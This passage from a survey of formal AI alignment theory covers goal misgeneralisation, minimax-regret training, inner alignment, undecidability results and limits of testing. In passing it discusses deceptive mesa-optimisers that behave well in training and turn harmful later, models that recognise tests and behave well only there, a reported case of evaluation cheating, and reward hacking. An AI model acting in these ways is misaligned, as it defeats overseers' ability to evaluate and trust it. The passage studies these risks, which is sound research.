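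Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Developers could do this by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. Both measures make the model satisfy its objective less well, which can help if the objective is wrong but may leave the model further from what the designer wants if the objective is right.

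### A model that misses its own objective

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious way to train a classifier is to give pneumonia cases 99 times as much weight in the loss. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, did this with a deep neural network that reads chest X-rays. They compared it with a network that they trained without weights and whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. If the unweighted network gives class $y$ the probability $q_y$, and $w_y$ is the weight of that class, the adjusted prediction is

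$$p_y=\frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}.$$

With two classes, an estimated 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 84%, and the system reports pneumonia whenever the original estimate is above 1%.

Autor and colleagues trained each version five times and scored both on the weighted loss. The average was 0.805 for weighted training and 7% lower, at 0.749, for the adjusted predictions. Even the worst adjusted run (0.755) had a lower loss than the best weighted one (0.796). The adjusted version also had a higher average utility on the human objective, 0.309 against 0.292. These figures use the best point in each training run, chosen on the test data, but for pneumonia the adjusted version was ahead throughout training. In six further comparisons, adjustment lowered the average weighted loss by between 1.4% and 27% and raised utility by between 0% and 4%.

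Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn how likely each disease is and also choose what to report. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. Suppose a network cannot yet distinguish X-rays with a 20% chance of pneumonia from an equal number with a 60% chance. Without weights, learning the difference lowers the expected loss by 0.086. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, it lowers the loss by only 0.0045, because the best weighted prediction is above 96% for both groups. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can instead strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. Many estimates were probably in that range, since only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so the explanation is less certain than the measured difference.

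The paper defines two kinds of alignment. *Internal alignment* means that training on a loss produces the model that does best on that loss. *External alignment* means that the model, combined with a rule for turning its predictions into decisions, maximises the human's expected utility. The weighted pneumonia network is neither internally nor externally aligned.

The terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment* come from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Outer alignment means that the specified objective matches the intended one. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and inner alignment means that this goal matches the specified objective. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more broadly, for any difference between the trained model and the best possible one.

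| Property | What it compares | Weighted pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | The specified and intended objectives | Holds, if 99 to 1 is the right ratio |
| Inner alignment | The trained model's own goal and the specified objective | Unclear, because a classifier may have no goal |
| Internal alignment | The trained model's loss and the lowest attainable loss | Fails |
| External alignment | The finished system's utility and the highest attainable utility | Fails |

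External alignment can therefore fail even when outer alignment holds. Autor and colleagues also use "inner" for the problem of choosing and "outer" for the problem of learning, which doesn't match the table.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains competent under new conditions but pursues an unintended goal that training did not distinguish well enough from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal under the new conditions, meaning that a little further training or a different prompt would be enough to make it do so. This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

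The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

Success rates alone can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

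A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost reward at one sphere after another, although it could observe each loss. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually loses no reward.

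An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its training data contains evidence against that goal. In another of their examples, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always faced monsters, so it learned to collect shields. It kept collecting too many after the monsters were gone, even though shields had never earned reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and behaved correctly.

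### One behaviour with two possible causes

Suppose two teams train agents for CoinRun, and both want the agent to collect the coin. Team A gives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin, which matches the goal. Team B carelessly gives the same reward for reaching the end of the level. Both teams train on levels where the coin is at the end, and both get an agent that runs to the right.

| | Team A | Team B |
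|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour when the coin is elsewhere | Runs past it to the end | Runs past it to the end |
| Reward for that run under the team's own objective | 0 | 10 |
| Likely result of further training with random coins | Collects the coin | Still runs to the end |

The agents can behave identically in every level, so watching them cannot reveal the cause. Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original training objective does reveal it. A low score means that generalisation failed, and a high score means that the objective was flawed. Further training on the new situations provides a second check. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' behaviour. More such levels would not help Team B, because its reward ignores the coin.

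The test only works if the training objective determines which behaviour is correct in the new situation. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents earned reward during training for reaching a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line during testing. They chose the gem 89% of the time, but the original task does not determine which choice was right. Rewards based on human judgement have the same limitation until someone judges the new case. Applying the test to GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation would require knowing the reward OpenAI used in training.

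### Training on the worst case

The CoinRun results suggest training on more levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how training could find such levels automatically. They assume that the specified reward is correct, and they call the unintended goal, such as reaching the end of the level, the "proxy goal".

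Let returns lie between 0 and 1. A level *separates* the goals by $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal has an intended return more than $C$ below the maximum for that level. Suppose such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and that in all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one.

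The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training pursues the unintended goal perfectly after deployment, where its intended return is more than $\beta C$ below the best. One such policy is optimal for the unintended goal everywhere and loses more than $C$ of the intended return in every separating level. In training, it loses at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of levels, so its average loss is at most $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=0.1\%$, $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.8$, a policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training and still lose more than 0.8 after deployment. The theorem does not show how likely training is to find such a policy.

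The alternative is *minimax-regret training*, which minimises the expected regret on the worst possible distribution $\Lambda$ of levels $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

Because a policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. This gives the second theorem, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

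The guarantee is strong because the theorem assumes that training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result in the worst case, which is much harder than doing so on average. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the separating levels and a reward that remains correct in them.

In practice, an algorithm acts as the adversary by selecting levels in which the agent's regret seems high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. Training on a fixed mix of levels produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the levels did. The strongest method, which also edited levels to create similar ones, worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

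That version calculated regret with an algorithm that solved each maze exactly, which is rarely possible in real tasks. A more realistic version compared the agent's return with the highest it had achieved in the same level. This version did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in the separating levels, so the method estimated the agent's regret poorly. The adversary also cannot select separating levels that never occur, although the method could succeed without any in the original mix if its edits could create them.

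Another difficulty arises when no policy can eliminate regret, for instance because the agent cannot see which of two doors hides the cheese. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), once the agent's regret does not exceed this unavoidable amount in any level, the adversary selects only levels where the agent cannot improve. Learning then stops, even if the agent could still do better in other levels. The paper proposes a refined objective and an algorithm that continues to learn in those levels.

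### What a proof of inner alignment would have to show

Minimax-regret training reduces the risk from situations that a simulator can produce. A proof of inner alignment would also have to cover models that behave well in every situation available during training and turn harmful later. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski sets out the argument that such a proof would have to defeat:

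1. A rich class of models contains some harmful mesa-optimisers.
2. Training narrows the class to the few models that score very well.
3. Some harmful mesa-optimisers score very well, since good behaviour during training may serve their goals.
4. Training may therefore return one of them.

A proof would have to show that the probability of this outcome is zero or extremely small. It would first need an exact definition of the models to exclude, since "conducts an internal search" is too vague. Demski calls a definition *tight* if excluding everything it covers would also exclude the harmful behaviour. Ordinary generalisation error is tight in this sense, because a model that makes no errors in deployment cannot turn harmful there. But a low error rate may not be enough. A system that errs once in a million decisions could do so at the most damaging moment, so Demski suggests weighting errors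 by their importance. Other candidate definitions, based on how much computation a model performs in use or whether it represents goals explicitly, may not be tight.

Demski doubts that a preference for simple models would exclude harmful ones by penalising the extra code that their goals and plans supposedly need. A model that predicts human text already has to represent goals and planning, because people have them. A short addition may also be enough to turn any harmless program into a harmful one. The harmful version would start out less probable because it is longer, but training data on which the two behave identically could not lower its odds relative to the harmless one. Penalising slow programs may not help either, since a harmful program can spread its extra computation over a long period.

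One promising method keeps, say, the 100 most plausible models and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. If at least one of the 100 is accurate and harmless, the method either gives that model's answer or asks. If the models make definite predictions and the person always answers correctly, each question eliminates at least one model, so the method asks at most 99 questions. The guarantee again depends on realizability, and in practice models on the list would have to be replaced whenever new evidence made others plausible.

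### How data favour one solution over another

Several models can fit the training data equally well, so a theory of inner alignment would also have to explain which one training selects. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* gives a partial answer for Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how Bayesian learning can favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one.

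Consider two regions of a network's possible weights, one around each solution. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution $u$ is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\big(-n\,\ell(u)-\lambda(u)\ln n\big),$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the solution's average loss on the data. The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda(u)$ measures complexity, and it is lower if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. If the simple solution has a loss higher by $\Delta\ell$ and a coefficient lower by $\Delta\lambda$, it remains more probable as long as

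$$\frac{n}{\ln n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

With $\Delta\lambda=10$ and $\Delta\ell=0.001$, the aligned solution becomes more probable only after about 117,000 examples. If the situations that separate the solutions are ten times rarer, $\Delta\ell$ falls to 0.0001 and the number rises to about 1.4 million. If they never occur, as with the cow detector that learned to look for grass, $\Delta\ell$ is zero, and more data of the same kind only makes the simple solution more probable.

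The formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) in which training approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, much as the theory would suggest. If the aligned solution is the more complex one, stopping training early could leave the model with a simpler, misaligned one. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. Whether a preference for simplicity helps or harms therefore depends on which solution the designer wants.

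UK AISI treats much of this as unsolved in its learning-theory research area. It asks whether local learning coefficients, measured during training, could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. It also asks whether researchers could reconstruct a mesa-optimiser's goal from saved versions of the model and its training data, and what minimum records developers would need to keep to make this possible.

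## How precision trades against relevance

A theorem applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there. The table lists the strongest theorem for each main definition, along with the assumption least likely to hold in practice.

| Definition | What stands for the intention | Strongest theorem | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reward function (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | A verifier of whole courses of events | Enough acceptable runs in a simulator limit the chance of catastrophe there | The reviewer recognises every catastrophe |
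| Unhackable proxy (Skalse and colleagues) | A reward function | On an open set of policies, only equivalent or trivial rewards are unhackable | Every policy in the set matters, however unlikely |
| Correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | A reward function | A lower bound on the true gain over a reference policy | The designer knows the correlation |
| Catastrophic value function (Cross and colleagues) | A value for each state | Some catastrophic proxy passes any sampling test that tolerates small errors | Optimising power has no limit |
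| Alignment learnability | A reward of 0 or 1 from a known class | A class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite | Every label is true |
| Aligned-PAC (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | A distribution over requirements | A few hundred fresh requirements can certify that serious violations are rare | The distribution represents what people want |
| Assistance game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | A parameter that only the human knows | The game reduces to a planning problem for one agent | The human follows the jointly computed plan |
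| Low regret despite traps (Kosoy) | A known reward function | The share of reward lost shrinks to zero as the horizon grows | The adviser never makes a fatal mistake |
| Minimax regret (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | The specified reward | Regret stays low on every distribution of levels | Training comes close to the best worst-case result |

The two negative results, on unhackable proxies and catastrophic value functions, require no data from people, but they don't show how likely a bad outcome is. The guarantees of good behaviour all depend on an accurate source of information about the intended goal, such as a reviewer, a set of labels, an adviser or a correct reward. Other researchers have looked for limits that apply under any definition of alignment.

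### Deciding alignment for every program

Suppose a procedure could read any program and decide whether it will ever tamper with its tests. For any program $M$ and input $w$, one could write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ internally and tampers with the tests if and only if $M$ stops. The procedure could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

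*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to a computable *judge*, which takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. A program is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. If every input has an acceptable output and at least one input also has an unacceptable output, no procedure can decide which programs are aligned. This holds even if the judge captures the designer's intention perfectly.

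The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems from parts and operations that developers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so it always produces an output. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ of them. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about $10^{236}$ inputs. Running the judge on each output, and replacing any that it rejects with a default it accepts, takes far less computation. The combined system always satisfies the judge, although it may be less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge.

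This guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent. The loop may never end, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. But their judge evaluates each output separately. If it allows the agent to delete a single file, the agent can delete every file, one step at a time. Preventing this requires a judge that evaluates whole sequences, like the verifier in the 2020 definition.

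They also conclude that alignment is decidable for any AI that always halts, but this requires a limit on the inputs too. For example, a program could take a number $n$, simulate $M$ for $n$ steps, and give an unacceptable answer if $M$ has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is aligned only if $M$ never stops.

### What a rulebook can confirm

Some AI agents write programs and submit them to a gatekeeper, which decides whether to run them. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) allows the gatekeeper to read the code and run it without a time limit. Every approval or refusal must come with a *certificate*, evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

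| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| On one given request, publish a signed statement before acting | No | Yes |

If a program ever takes a forbidden action, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no finite record can show that it never will. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Leaks of secrets can also be hard to confirm. If a program has published less when run with one secret than with another, it may have stopped, or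 it may just be slower.

In general, certificates can cover a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record is enough to show that a program meets it, whatever the program does later. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form wherever possible. But such a requirement can't rule out later harm, since a program that publishes its signed statement can go on to delete every file.

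A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must also leave out some safe ones. One such safe program searches for a certificate, valid under the rulebook, that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and act, and the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. So there is no certificate, and the program never acts and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks certificates. Adding it to the rulebook as an exception creates a new rulebook, which leaves out another safe program of the same kind.

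If a program is limited to $T$ steps, a gatekeeper can always reach the right verdict by running it in isolation for $T$ steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict that comes early enough for the program to act on it within $T$ steps is therefore wrong. Limiting a program's memory also makes the question decidable, but not practical to answer. A program with 100 bits of memory can have about $10^{30}$ states, and a checker that is always right needs roughly that many steps for some such programs.

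However, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, rather than a classification of every program. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

Difficult programs are also rare among random ones. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while running them for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is less reassuring for code from a model trained to pass the gatekeeper's checks, because such training rewards the model for any unsafe program that the checks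 miss.

### What testing cannot distinguish

An evaluator who sees only a system's behaviour has less information than this gatekeeper. For any finite set of tests, a harmless system and a harmful one can give the same answers on every test and differ on other inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations generally can't certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs.

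Random testing can still give a probabilistic guarantee, as it did for policies in a simulator. By the same formula, about three million tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than one in a million inputs from the same distribution.

This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary requests, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It fails 0.1% of tests overall and has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If it couldn't recognise tests, the chance would be 5%. Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can inflate safety scores.

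Assumptions about how the system works can reduce the number of tests to a handful, as in Brown and colleagues' driving test for values. But the evaluator then has to justify those assumptions without relying on the test.

### The cost of agreement between ideal agents

Even perfectly rational and honest agents with unlimited computing power may need a lot of communication to become aligned. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers $N$ agents, some of them human, and $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and update them as they exchange messages. They agree on an objective once their expected values for it differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

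Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. A stronger bound holds for methods that first reconcile the agents' beliefs in a particular way and in which each bit of a message has a limited effect on them. If $\nu$ is the initial distance between beliefs, such methods can need on the order of

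$$M N^2\big[D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big]$$

bits. Agreement is always possible, and Nayebi gives an algorithm that takes at most on the order of $MN^2D+M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages. For agents with limited computing power, the cost can grow exponentially with $D$.

In the talk slides *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) concludes from this kind of result that developers should avoid anything already inefficient for ideal agents, since agents in practice may malfunction or fail to cooperate.

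This argument uses the best possible agents on the worst possible tasks. The rule therefore follows for weaker agents on the same task, but not for a real task that is easier than the constructed one.

The general bound is also small unless the number of objectives is huge. Ignoring constants, ten agents with 1,000 objectives and $\varepsilon=0.01$ need about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. For two agents, the bound is of the same order as the number of bits one agent needs to send the other $M$ numbers to the required precision. The slides suggest that brain-computer interfaces would not solve alignment by themselves because the minimum number of bits could be too large. By this bound alone, the minimum would be too large only in something like Nayebi's extreme case, in which every possible state needs its own objective.

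The number of states is a more serious obstacle. For two agents, two objectives, $\nu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second bound is about $10^{30}$ bits if 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, but below 1,000 bits if only ten features matter. This bound also shrinks to the general bound if the agents start with the same beliefs.

Nayebi therefore advises developers to choose few objectives, use the structure of their tasks, and train models on human preferences so that people and models start with similar beliefs. According to the slides, making a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power plant.

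Nayebi also describes reward hacking as "globally inevitable" in large task spaces, because a finite sample covers rare, high-loss states poorly. Poor coverage makes exploits easy to miss, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy will find them. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical situations, much as Aligned-PAC can include a separate requirement for rare road hazards.

### Desiderata first or algorithms first

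To get results like these, researchers start from a property they want and ask what achieving it would require. In her programme, Kosoy likewise begins with what an aligned agent has to achieve, such as low regret on its user's goal, then asks under which assumptions this is possible, and leaves efficient algorithms for later. Byrnes calls this a desiderata-first approach. He prefers to start from the kind of algorithm that an advanced AI is likely to use and ask how a system built that way could go wrong.

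Kosoy's impossibility proof showed that solving the problem of traps requires another source of information, such as an adviser, rather than a better exploration algorithm. But the systems companies build may not satisfy the conditions of her theorem.

A strong enough regret bound would also rule out harmful goals formed during training, because a system that pursued them would have high regret. But if Byrnes is right that nobody can prove such a bound without first dealing with those goals, requiring the bound states the inner alignment problem without making it easier to solve.

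Precise desiderata may become more valuable if AI systems take over much of the mathematical work. An automated researcher can try to prove an exact conjecture and a proof checker can verify the result, but neither can work from an instruction to make AI safe. On this view, the theorist's main job would be to decide what needs proving.

A proof checker cannot show whether a definition is good, though. It would have caught the slips in the 2020 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but it would also have accepted the corrected theorem, under which a model that recommends lethal doses counts as safe. People would still have to test each definition on examples like that one before using a machine to prove anything about it.

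### Aligned with what, and for whom

Großmann objects that alignment has no well-defined target. If harmful results count as evidence of misalignment, the verdict on a system can change long after it has acted. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, as its developers wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, people could then call that AI misaligned. To avoid this, someone has to fix the target in advance. But people disagree about values, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI systems. Großmann calls this last effect *performative target shift*, after performative prediction.

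A related objection comes from LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. In economics, a principal-agent problem can arise when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). LaCroix locates misalignment in AI along three axes:

- The system's objective may differ from the principal's.
- The principal may be unable to observe or verify what the system does.
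- The principals, who include developers, users and others affected by the system, may want different things.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. A system could be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet serve one group to the detriment of the rest. LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and that institutions have to keep answering it.

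Most of the definitions in the table have only one intended objective, so they leave out the third axis. They can still describe a conflict if applied to each party in turn. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, worth 10 to the firm and 2 to local residents, or a quiet one, worth 8 to each.

| Whose return counts | Regret of the fast route | Regret of the quiet route |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's | 0 | 2 |
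| The residents' | 6 | 0 |
| The average of the two | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. They show how much each party loses under each choice of whose return to count. This is useful to whoever has to decide, but it doesn't determine whose return should count.

A guarantee can also remain useful after a limited change in values. If no policy's return changes by more than $c$, the regret of any policy rises by at most $2c$, because the policy can lose at most $c$ and the best alternative can gain at most $c$. A large change can make the guarantee useless. If the system might cause the change, the designer can specify the goals people had before they used it, as Kosoy's proposed protocol does, but someone has to decide that those earlier goals are the right ones.

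Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But he also objects that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, which used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Organisations of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He notes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

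The objection would hold even if they had been. For example, two irrigation systems might each stay within a limit of 60 units of water from a reservoir that holds 100, and still empty it together. A limit on the total would prevent this. Any of the definitions that apply to whole courses of events could include such a limit, but someone would have to realise that both systems draw on the same reservoir.
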